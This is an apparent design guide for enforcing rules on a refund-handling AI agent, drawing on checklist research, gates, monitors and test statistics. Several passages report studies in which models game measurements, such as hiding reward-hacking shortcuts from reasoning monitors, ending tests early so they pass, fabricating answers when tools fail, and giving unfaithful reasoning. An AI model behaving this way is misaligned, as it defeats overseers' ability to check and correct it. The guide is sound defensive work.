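Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 planned gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. Every team went through the parts of the checklist due before the anaesthetic and before the first incision, and 80% went through the part at the end. But the quality of completion was 47% on video and 89% in the records. A record that a check took place may therefore be accurate and still make the check look more careful than it was.

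These gaps may help explain why checklists have had such different results. Raman and colleagues report that deaths fell by 35% in one early study. After Ontario required all its hospitals to use the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, researchers there found no decline in deaths or complications. Teams under a mandate may have filled in the form without doing the checks, as the observers' findings suggest. But the early hospitals may have improved for other reasons, or had more room to improve, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

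A form can also be accurate without showing that something went wrong. Raman and colleagues studied 380 complex heart operations at a Chicago hospital, where observers confirmed that the teams paused for the checklist. The nurses recorded full compliance in all 30 cases where something went wrong, with results ranging from a delay to a patient's death.

In three of these cases, heart transplant patients reached the operating room without having received their anti-rejection drugs. Doctors had ordered the drugs the night before, in a set that mixed orders for the intensive care nurses with orders for the anaesthetist. The nurses had not given these drugs before and probably did not realise it was their job. The checklist covered antibiotics and precautions but not anti-rejection drugs. The electronic record listed orders on one screen and administered drugs on another, and nothing alerted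 the surgeons to an order that nobody had carried out.

Anyone who compared the two screens could have read the condition. Raman and colleagues recommend changing the electronic record to give more feedback on the status of each order. A shop should likewise check whether its systems already contain a fact before relying on a proxy for it.

### A checklist used as both notepad and proof

A trauma team has minutes to find and treat a patient's most dangerous injuries. In 2012, a children's hospital in the United States gave the doctors who lead these teams a paper checklist with 53 items. In *Checklist as a Memory Externalization Tool during a Critical Care Process*, Sarcevic, Zhang and colleagues examined 163 used checklists and found handwritten notes on 77%. The leaders had written down blood pressures, injuries and drug doses, sometimes crossing out old values and adding new ones. The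 hospital had introduced the checklist to make teams follow the protocol, but the leaders also used it as a memory aid. The researchers compare this to how pilots rely on cockpit instruments, citing Hutchins.

The notes are better evidence of work than the ticks. To write "117/74" beside an item, a leader has to get a blood pressure reading or invent one, whereas ticking a box takes the same effort whether or not anyone did the task. A few sheets had all 53 boxes ticked and no notes. Leaders ticked the item for giving fluid or blood on only 14% of all sheets, so the fully ticked sheets probably did not describe what the teams had done.

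The hospital later moved the checklist to a tablet, which recorded the time of each tick. Sarcevic, Marsic and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Factors Associated with Clinical Checklist Compliance*, compared these logs with video of 98 cases, looking at 32 tasks in each. Medical experts judged from the video whether the team had completed each task.

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
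| Leader ticked the item | 2,256 | 606 |
| Leader did not tick the item | 134 | 140 |

The teams completed 76% of all tasks and 79% of those the leader ticked, so a tick added very little information. Leaders ticked 94% of the completed tasks, but also 81% of the uncompleted ones. A missing tick was more informative, since teams completed only 49% of the unticked tasks.

Most of the explanations Sarcevic and colleagues found are innocent. Some leaders ticked the item for a drip when they saw a nurse begin to insert it. Others ticked tasks the ambulance crew had already done, or missed a spoken result because of the noise. In 94 cases the leader ticked an eye examination that doctors often do early, while checking the pupils. The experts counted it as missing because it was not part of the later head-to-toe examination. Excluding that item lowers the 81% only to 79%.

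Even accurate ticks could come too early. Leaders made 15% of them before the team had started the task and 16% while the team was still working on it. The task was therefore complete only a little more than half the time when a leader ticked the box. Such a tick may be good enough for an audit the next day, but a gate that used it to release the next step would often do so too soon.

### Too many alarms

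A proxy can also be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the condition it tracks is rare. Suppose the shop alerts a supervisor whenever the count of repeated offers looks suspicious, and this proxy is right 90% of the time, whether or not the agent is pressuring the customer. If the agent pressures customers in 10 of 1,000 conversations, the supervisor receives nine correct alerts and 99 false ones.

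A supervisor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time, so a busy one has little reason to keep reading them. People who get many false alarms tend to respond slowly or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is a familiar problem with hospital bedside monitors. Besanson cites research in which people who got frequent alerts either approved everything without looking or began to ignore the alerts. In both cases the company appears to have human oversight but gets little benefit from it.

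Lowering the threshold to catch the tenth conversation would produce more false alerts and might cause the supervisor to miss some of the other nine. The shop would do better to interrupt the supervisor only when a quick response could still help the customer, and save the other alerts for a regular review.

### Errors in the enforcement layer

Besanson measured how errors in a gate affect the number of violations. In each simulated run, a purchasing agent handled 1,000 orders, and the gate had to stop any order above €50,000 that lacked approval. The agent's reward was the total amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break the rule. Besanson then made the gate's check miss some forbidden orders and made enforcement sometimes fail altogether, as it would if the monitor were down or the agent could bypass it. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

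| Forbidden orders that the check missed | Enforcement failures | Violations per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.46 |
| 0% | 5% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0% | 2.52 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.66 |

Even the worst gate in the table let through far fewer violations than the 26.8 that occurred when the company checked only afterwards. The results are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If the check misses 10% of forbidden orders and enforcement fails 5% of the time, 14.5% of the forbidden orders should get through, or about 3.9 of 26.8. The simulated figure was 3.66.

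The violations that remain depend on both errors in enforcement and the number of opportunities for violation, unless the gate is perfect. Besanson concludes that they depend only on the errors, but the experiment varied the error rates and kept the mix of orders the same. With twice as many forbidden orders and the same imperfect gate, one would expect about twice as many violations.

For rules whose conditions cannot be read directly, the simulation is optimistic in two further ways. First, it counts only violations of the rule as programmed. If a company uses the €50,000 limit as a proxy for risky purchases, a perfect gate will record zero violations even if the agent makes risky purchases at €40,000. Besanson acknowledges that a system with a badly chosen condition "complies with the wrong rule". Second, the simulated errors occur at random, and the simulation doesn't include a language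 model. A real agent that gains from getting past a check may find the check's weak points and exploit them repeatedly.

### Rewarding the reading

A proxy often works well until someone rewards the agent for scoring well on it. Suppose an agent pressures customers in 100 conversations a month, 90 times by repeating a declined offer and ten times with a single forceful message. Counting repeated offers would catch 90 of the 100 cases. The shop then trains the agent to keep that count low. The agent stops repeating offers, but in half of those 90 conversations it sends a forceful message instead. Pressure has fallen from 100 conversations to 55, but the count is now zero and detects none of the remaining cases.

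This can happen whenever an agent can change a reading more easily than it can meet the condition. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and an agent that treats customers well gets the same score as one that has only learned to avoid raising the count. In AgentTime, the agents that slept until their time was up satisfied the timer in a similar way. Even without training, a shop that keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the count looks good also selects for a low count, whether or not the pressure drops.

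Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

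Someone who monitored this run by searching the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number that the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled.

In a similar Google run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty, and not training in general, made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, and the 26% figure counts features that tend to accompany shortcuts rather than the shortcuts themselves. But OpenAI had a similar result in 2025, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). When researchers penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it cheated less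 often but did not stop, and it stopped mentioning cheating in its reasoning.

Google cites its result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A shop can apply the same principle by using separate measurements for checking the agent and for rewarding it. If staff review a sample of conversations for pressure, the shop can keep their verdicts out of the agent's training and use them only to check whether the training worked.

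### The agent's own report

The agent's own report of whether it complied is the weakest sensor for a condition that cannot be read directly, though it is the easiest to obtain. The same model chose the action and writes the report, so whatever led it to misjudge the customer will probably distort the report too. It can write "I did not pressure the customer" as easily when that is false as when it is true. If graders prefer reassuring reports, training can also make the reports more reassuring without changing the conduct. A courier's delivery scan has none of these weaknesses, because another company produces it in the course of its own work. NOMOS keeps the agent's statements out of its store of facts.

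A report can be unreliable even without these problems. In the trauma teams, leaders mostly stood at the foot of the bed and ticked off other people's tasks on a checklist. They had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, yet about a fifth of their ticks were wrong. An agent that reports on its own work is in a worse position.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably reveal why it acted. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is old, and newer ones may behave better. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely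 to cheat on complex tasks. Assurances from such models will be true more often. But if an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 cases and denies it, its report on that case will look the same as its reports on the other 999.

An agent's admission that it broke a rule is more useful than its assurance that it complied, because an agent seldom has a reason to invent a fault. In OpenAI's research, according to Naru News, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the agent ended tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor that also read the agent's reasoning caught 95%. The shop should therefore let an agent's report trigger a review but never cancel one.

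### When an imperfect proxy beats none

Hospitals still use checklists, and a shop owner could reasonably reply that a poor proxy for pressure is better than nothing. Some of the trauma research supports this. *Effects of the application of a checklist during trauma resuscitations*, a systematic review, includes a study in which the odds that a team completed a task in the first examination rose by a factor of 2.66 after a checklist was introduced. For a task that teams had completed 70% of the time, this would raise the rate to about 86%. In another study, teams did 18 of 19 tasks more often with a checklist.

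These gains come from reminding people to do the work, and they don't require the ticks to be accurate. Filling in more of a checklist doesn't guarantee better work. Kulp, Sarcevic and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Paper and Digital Checklists on Team Performance*, found only minor improvements in teamwork when trauma leaders moved from paper to a tablet. In *Checklist Design Reconsidered*, an electronic trauma checklist led leaders to complete more of the list but didn't change how the teams performed the tasks. A shop may therefore have good reason to keep a reminder in its agent's instructions even if it ignores the agent's claims to have followed it.

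A proxy is useful evidence that a condition holds only if its readings differ enough between allowed and forbidden cases. The trauma leaders' ticks barely met this standard, because they raised the probability that a task was complete by only three percentage points. A shop can test its proxy by having people judge a few hundred conversations without seeing the count, then comparing the counts for the acceptable conversations with those for the rest.

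The value of a proxy also depends on whether the shop uses it to block conversations or to choose which ones to review. Besanson adds up the costs of blocking allowed actions, letting forbidden ones through and asking people, each weighted by how often it occurs. A proxy is worth using if it lowers the total. In the example with 108 alerts, a gate that blocked every flagged conversation would stop nine cases of pressure and interrupt 99 acceptable conversations. That makes sense only if one case of pressure is worse for the shop than 11 needless interruptions. If staff instead review the flagged conversations, they can find nine of the ten cases by reading 108 conversations rather than all 1,000.

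The proxy must also keep tracking the condition. It is most likely to do so if nobody gains from a good reading, or if the only practical way to get one is to do what the rule asks. Reviewers can check whether it still does by sampling conversations that the proxy did not flag. In the example, only one of the 892 unflagged conversations involved pressure, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain none. If reviewers start to find several, the agent has probably moved to forms of pressure that the count does not detect.

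Finally, a good proxy reading does not justify relaxing other checks. Sarcevic and colleagues warn that a false tick gives "false reassurance" that a team has done a task, which can be worse than an empty box if it stops someone from looking at the patient. They recommend combining ticks with other sources. In operating rooms, for example, researchers have used motion and light sensors on a ventilator to detect when a team inserts or removes a breathing tube. A false tick does not affect such a sensor, so if the two disagree, the team has reason to look again.

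## A worked design for a refund agent with five rules

The shop has to finish writing its agent's five rules before it can choose sensors for them. In this design, the 30 days start when the item the customer wants to return is delivered. The ten minutes include time waiting for the customer, and a case is finished once the agent has resolved it or handed it to a person. If the customer has not confirmed a refund by the ten-minute limit, the agent hands the case over without paying.

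| Rule | Condition | Sensor | Reading | Who checks | If the reading is missing | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only within 30 days | The courier delivered this item at most 30 days ago | Courier's record and the harness's clock | In each order lookup: "Delivered 1 March, 41 days ago, 11 days past the limit" | Gate, before each refund | The gate holds the refund and a person decides | The courier's record is wrong |
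| Get confirmation before each refund | The customer agreed to this item, amount and destination, and no earlier refund used that yes | A form with a button for each refund | After each click: "Lamp, $40, original card: confirmed 14:05" | Gate, which compares the form with the refund | The shop does not pay, and the agent may send the form again | The customer clicks without reading |
| Spend at most $2 on tool calls | Spending so far plus the highest possible cost of the next call is at most $2 | The harness's running total and a price list | After every call: "Spent $1.55 of $2.00, $0.45 left" | Gate, before each paid call | The gate assumes the highest listed price | A supplier charges more than its listed price |
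| Finish within ten minutes | The agent resolves the case or hands it over within ten minutes of the customer's first message | The harness's clock | With every message: "Six minutes left", plus advice to hand over when less than two and a half minutes remain | A timer, which starts the handover at nine minutes | The harness hands the case over at once | The agent hurries, or gives up cases it could have finished |
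| Do not pressure the customer | The agent's messages do not push the customer to give up a refund | A count of offers, a second model and staff review | After a refusal: "Store credit declined, do not offer it again" | A gate limits offers, and staff review conversations | The agent makes no offers | A forceful message that neither the count nor the second model catches |

A timer enforces the time limit because a gate can't. At nine minutes, it blocks new refunds and transfers the case, which leaves a minute for the handover.

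The gate or the harness, not the model, decides what happens when a reading is missing, because the model may fill the gap with a wrong answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail in 2,100 runs of four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. A monitor that checked the agent's work against tool outputs and flagged what to correct reduced the share only from 17.3% to 10.8%.

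The agent also needs a working way to hand a case to a person. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which a large refund needs approval from Finance, but no such approval exists. One wrong reply is to tell the customer that Finance has the request. To prevent this, the shop's harness can create the handover ticket itself and send the customer a standard message with the ticket number.

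### Confirming each refund

The shop can change how customers confirm so that it doesn't have to work out which refund a customer's yes refers to. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer service in regulated industries, uses such an arrangement. The agent prepares a draft, the customer confirms its details, and the harness submits the draft only if those details still match.

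For the lamp, this takes four steps:

1. The agent requests a refund by giving the order number and the item.
2. The harness fills in the amount and the original payment method, and the gate checks the delivery date.
3. If the order is inside the window, the customer receives a form: "Refund $40 for the lamp to your original card?"
4. When the customer clicks yes, the gate checks everything again and the harness pays.

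The agent needs to check the shop's policy before asking a customer to confirm a refund, because customers can agree to refunds that the policy forbids. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who had paid for a tablet with a gift card but wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The agent proposed this and the customer agreed. A gate then blocked the payment, so the agent had to withdraw its offer. The customer called this "ridiculous" before accepting the gift card.

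If the customer returns the lamp and the shade together, one form can list both with a separate box for each. The agent then doesn't have to decide whether one yes covers several changes, a question that caused most of the disputed refusals in the NOMOS trial. The harness also pays as soon as the customer confirms, so the agent can't forget to. In Uddin and colleagues' analysis of failed conversations, 70.3% of the failures were required actions the agent never took.

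A payment may go through even though the tool reports an error or a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the action has already happened before trying again. After any error, the harness should look for the refund in the payment system's records. If the refund is there, the harness marks the customer's confirmation as used. If not, it tries again with the same confirmation, so the customer doesn't have to confirm twice.

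The form ensures one step but doesn't change the rest of the agent's conduct. In CXBench, seven models reached the correct result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but only 13.8% of runs also met all the procedural requirements, such as giving the customer a legally required notice. GPT-5.4 met both standards in 20.8% of runs when the harness submitted its drafts and 0.8% when it submitted them itself. Nearly all of that gap came from checks on the submission step. Without those checks, GPT-5.4 scored 18.3% when it submitted its own drafts, and the remaining 2.5-point difference could be due to chance.

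### Keeping pressure off the customer

The shop has to decide how far to trust an imperfect sensor to enforce the rule against pressure. Before it adds any sensor, it should check its own instructions for pressure. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply from a support agent whose instructions required it to offer an extension and a 50% credit before honouring a refund request. The agent refused and told the customer why. This is a single reply, and another model might have followed the script. If the shop deletes such a script and doesn't reward the agent for refunds it avoids, it removes a reason for pressure without having to detect pressure.

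Next, the shop can provide a tool that sends a store-credit offer in fixed, neutral words and that the gate allows once per case. The agent could still make offers in its own messages, so a second model reads each conversation afterwards and flags possible pressure on the customer for staff to review. Staff also read every complaint and a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Tests of such second models suggest that the shop should not treat a pass as proof of good conduct. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in conversations at a simulated refund desk and asked a mid-sized model to check each step. It caught every fault that left the final reply unchanged, such as a refund without an eligibility check. It was much worse at catching invented promises in replies. Of the four that Mohammadi added, it flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts.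 In CXBench, a stronger model agreed with an expert on 88.3% of 120 runs, but the expert rejected about 30% of the runs that the model had passed. The model may do worse on new conversations, because the researchers used these runs to refine its instructions.

The second model doesn't block messages in this design, because pressure is rare and most blocks would probably be mistakes. Some customers will therefore feel pressured before anyone notices, so the shop lets them reverse a choice of store credit within a week. The shop can promise customers at most one standard offer per case, but not that they will never feel pressured.

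### Four versions of the 30-day rule

Once the gate's rules have passed a replay over old transcripts, the shop can test the design one rule at a time, with simulated customers and no real money. For the 30-day rule, it writes 140 pairs of cases that differ only in the delivery date, which is 12 days ago in one and 41 in the other. No customer mentions the date. The agent handles all 280 cases in four versions:

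1. **Rule alone.** The instructions state the rule, but the order lookup returns no date.
2. **Rule and reading.** The lookup returns the delivery date and whether the order is inside the window.
3. **Rule, reading and gate.** The gate also checks the date before each refund.
4. **Rule and false reading.** The lookup shows the 41-day orders as 12 days old and the 12-day orders as 41 days old, with the gate's date check turned off.

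Everything else stays the same, including the confirmation form. In the three versions without the gate's date check, the refund tool must be able to refund late orders, or there would be no violations to count. The numbers in the next table are invented to show how to score the results.

| Version | On-time orders paid | Late orders paid | Violation rate | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 120 of 140 | 80 of 140 | 40% of 200 refunds | 20 |
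| Rule and reading | 135 of 140 | 15 of 140 | 10% of 150 refunds | 5 |
| Rule, reading and gate | 133 of 140 | 3 of 140 | 2% of 136 refunds | 7 |
| Rule and false reading | 12 of 140 | 131 of 140 | 92% of 143 refunds | 128 |

The fourth version shows whether the agent's behaviour follows the display. In this example it does, since the agent now pays for almost all the late orders and refuses almost all the others. If it had paid for about 15 late orders with either reading, the reading's value would have had little influence, and the improvement from the first version to the second would need another explanation, such as the extra line making the agent more cautious.

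An agent that follows its display will also follow it when it is wrong. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared true, false and missing search results while keeping the agent's prompt and tools the same. On questions that required facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 44.8 out of 100 with true results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with false ones. GPT-4o, a larger but old model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions. Both models did worse with persistently false results than with none, but when only an early result was false and later searches returned true ones, the small model's score recovered to 39.1.

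More recent models resist false readings better, but not reliably. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that put plausible false answers into the search results of 14 models, which repeated them 68.0% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the models switched to the false answer 56.4% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated about half the false answers. Models sometimes wrote the right answer in their reasoning but still gave the user the false one without a warning. Telling models to verify tool results reduced these errors and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

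The refund agent has no memory of the delivery date to compare with the display, so following a false date is not in itself a fault. The shop can test whether the agent notices contradictions by adding test cases in which the customer writes "it came six weeks ago" while the display shows 12 days. In these cases, the agent should ask about the date or hand the case over.

The same four versions work for most of the other rules. For spending or time, the false reading gives the wrong amount remaining. For confirmation, it shows "confirmed" when the customer has clicked no. For repeated offers, it shows that the agent has not yet offered store credit when the customer has already declined it. The agent can see that refusal in the conversation, so this last case tests whether it trusts the display over what it can read for itself.

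### A checker separate from the gate

The scoring program should use the simulator's true dates, which the gate never receives. If it used the same order lookup as the gate, it would approve every refund that the gate had wrongly allowed. Someone who has not seen the gate's code should write the scoring program from the shop's policy. But both writers may still misread the policy in the same way, as happened with the airline rules in NOMOS. A person should therefore also check a sample of the program's verdicts.

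A judge that reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply is a poor substitute, because it can't detect faults that leave the reply unchanged. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of such faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free conversations just as often because its input was identical in both. The shop should therefore run any judge on matched good and bad cases and report the difference between how often it flags the bad ones and how often it flags the good ones.

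The checker should report violations, over-refusals and task success separately. A case succeeds if a customer with an on-time order gets the right refund, or if a customer with a late order gets a correct explanation or reaches a person. Success needs its own column because safeguards can raise or lower it. In the closest published comparison, Uddin and colleagues gave agents a running record of everything they had looked up and a gate that used it. Across three models, the single-attempt success rate rose by 6 to 25 percentage points on retail tasks but fell by 4 to 14 points on telephone-company tasks.

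Uddin and colleagues' main comparison changed the record and the gate together. But the gate had no rules for their medical appointment tasks, so only the record could have helped there. Single-attempt success on those tasks rose by 8 to 10 points, though there were only 20 tasks. The shop's second and third versions separate the effects of the record and the gate for its own agent.

### How many cases the shop needs

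Suppose the shop wants to know whether the gate really reduces the violation rate from 10% to 2%. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a formula for comparing two percentages. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). These choices supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96, and 0.06 is the average of the two rates:

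*n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.06 × 0.94) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98))² ÷ (0.10 − 0.02)² ≈ 137*

The shop therefore needs about 140 cases per version that end in a refund, because the violation rate counts only refunds that the agent pays. A good agent will decline half the test cases, so the test has 280. Detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies the same formula to rates of 10% and 5% and gets 433 per group.

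Running the same cases in every version makes it possible to use McNemar's test, a more sensitive comparison that Zhang and colleagues also used. It considers only the cases in which two versions have different results. Suppose 12 cases contain a violation only without the gate and one only with it. If the gate made no difference, each of those 13 cases would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

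Suppose instead that the gated version pays 300 refunds without a violation. The true rate may still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 independent cases without a violation about 5% of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If no events occur in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*.

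Even a false-alarm rate of a few percent can make many of a judge's flags wrong. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free conversations, but by a slightly stricter calculation, its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real conversations contained a fault, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

The shop needs test cases with different orders, customers and requests, because running 30 cases ten times each does not produce 300 independent cases. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave models five attempts at the same writing task. The extra attempts improved results only about two fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because the models tended to repeat their failures.

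The agent can also follow all five rules together much less often than it follows each one. If it follows each rule in 95% of cases, and failures are independent, it follows all five in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). To follow all five in 95% of cases, it would have to follow each one in about 99%. If failures are not independent, an agent that follows each rule in 95% of cases could follow all five in anywhere from 75% of cases, if no two failures occur in the same case, to 95%, if failures always occur together.

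Vasileva found that failures to follow different instructions in the same response were nearly independent, which supports multiplying the rates for the individual rules. Most exceptions involved instructions that relied on the same thing. For example, a wrong number of sentences broke every instruction that depended on the sentence count. The shop's 30-day rule and ten-minute limit both use the harness's clock, so a wrong clock could break both. The shop should therefore also count the cases in which the agent kept all five rules.

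### Wording and the number of rules

Two influences other than readings and gates could produce a difference between versions. One is the wording of the rule. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test suite called WISE to measure its effect. They asked models to answer 100 short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and changed only the sentence that set the limit. The table shows how often nine models complied.

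| Wording of the limit | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% |

The 21-point gap is much larger than the eight points the shop hopes to detect. Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because the third sentence is positive and did almost as badly as the fourth. When the task was to produce data in a strict format, "avoid" even did better than the positive wording, with 20.6% compliance compared with 13.1%. The meaning seems clear enough to people, since all five human judges agreed that two of the wordings in the wider study required exactly the same count. Compliance with those two still differed by 12.2 points. WISE covers short English answers, so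 its results can't predict how much the wording of a refund rule matters.

To hold wording constant, the shop should use the same sentence for the 30-day rule, in the same place, in all four versions and change only the lookup result. In the version without a reading, the lookup can return a line of similar length that gives no information about the date, much as Sehgal and colleagues repeated the total time without saying how much was left. The shop should then repeat the comparison with two other wordings, chosen before it sees any results. If the gate helps with only one of the three wordings, the benefit probably depends on that wording.

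The number of rules matters too. Vasileva tested 15 models on writing tasks with one to 12 simultaneous requirements, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and programs checked the results. The average share of requirements that a model met closely followed this equation, where *k* is the number of requirements:

*share met = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)*

The share of requirements met falls from 72% with one requirement to about 52% with five and 41% with eight. With eight, models met all of them 5.7% of the time. That is far higher than the result of multiplying eight 41% chances together, because some models and some requirements are much more reliable than the average. A shop should therefore multiply its own agent's rates, not published averages. Vasileva's requirements had nothing to do with tools. Even the best model in the study, GPT-5.5, met all of them less than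 half the time once there were seven.

If a shop moves three of its five rules into a gate and deletes them from the instructions, the agent might follow the remaining two better simply because it has fewer to follow. By Vasileva's equation, going from five requirements to two would raise the share met from 52% to 66%. The shop would mistakenly credit the gate for this improvement.

To prevent this, the shop should keep all five rules in the instructions in every version, even those the gate enforces. Vasileva shuffled the order of the requirements and checked that the longer lists did not contain harder ones. The shop can likewise shuffle the rules for each case and use that case's order in all four versions. After measuring the gate's effect, it can remove the enforced rules from the instructions in a fifth version to measure the effect of a shorter list separately.
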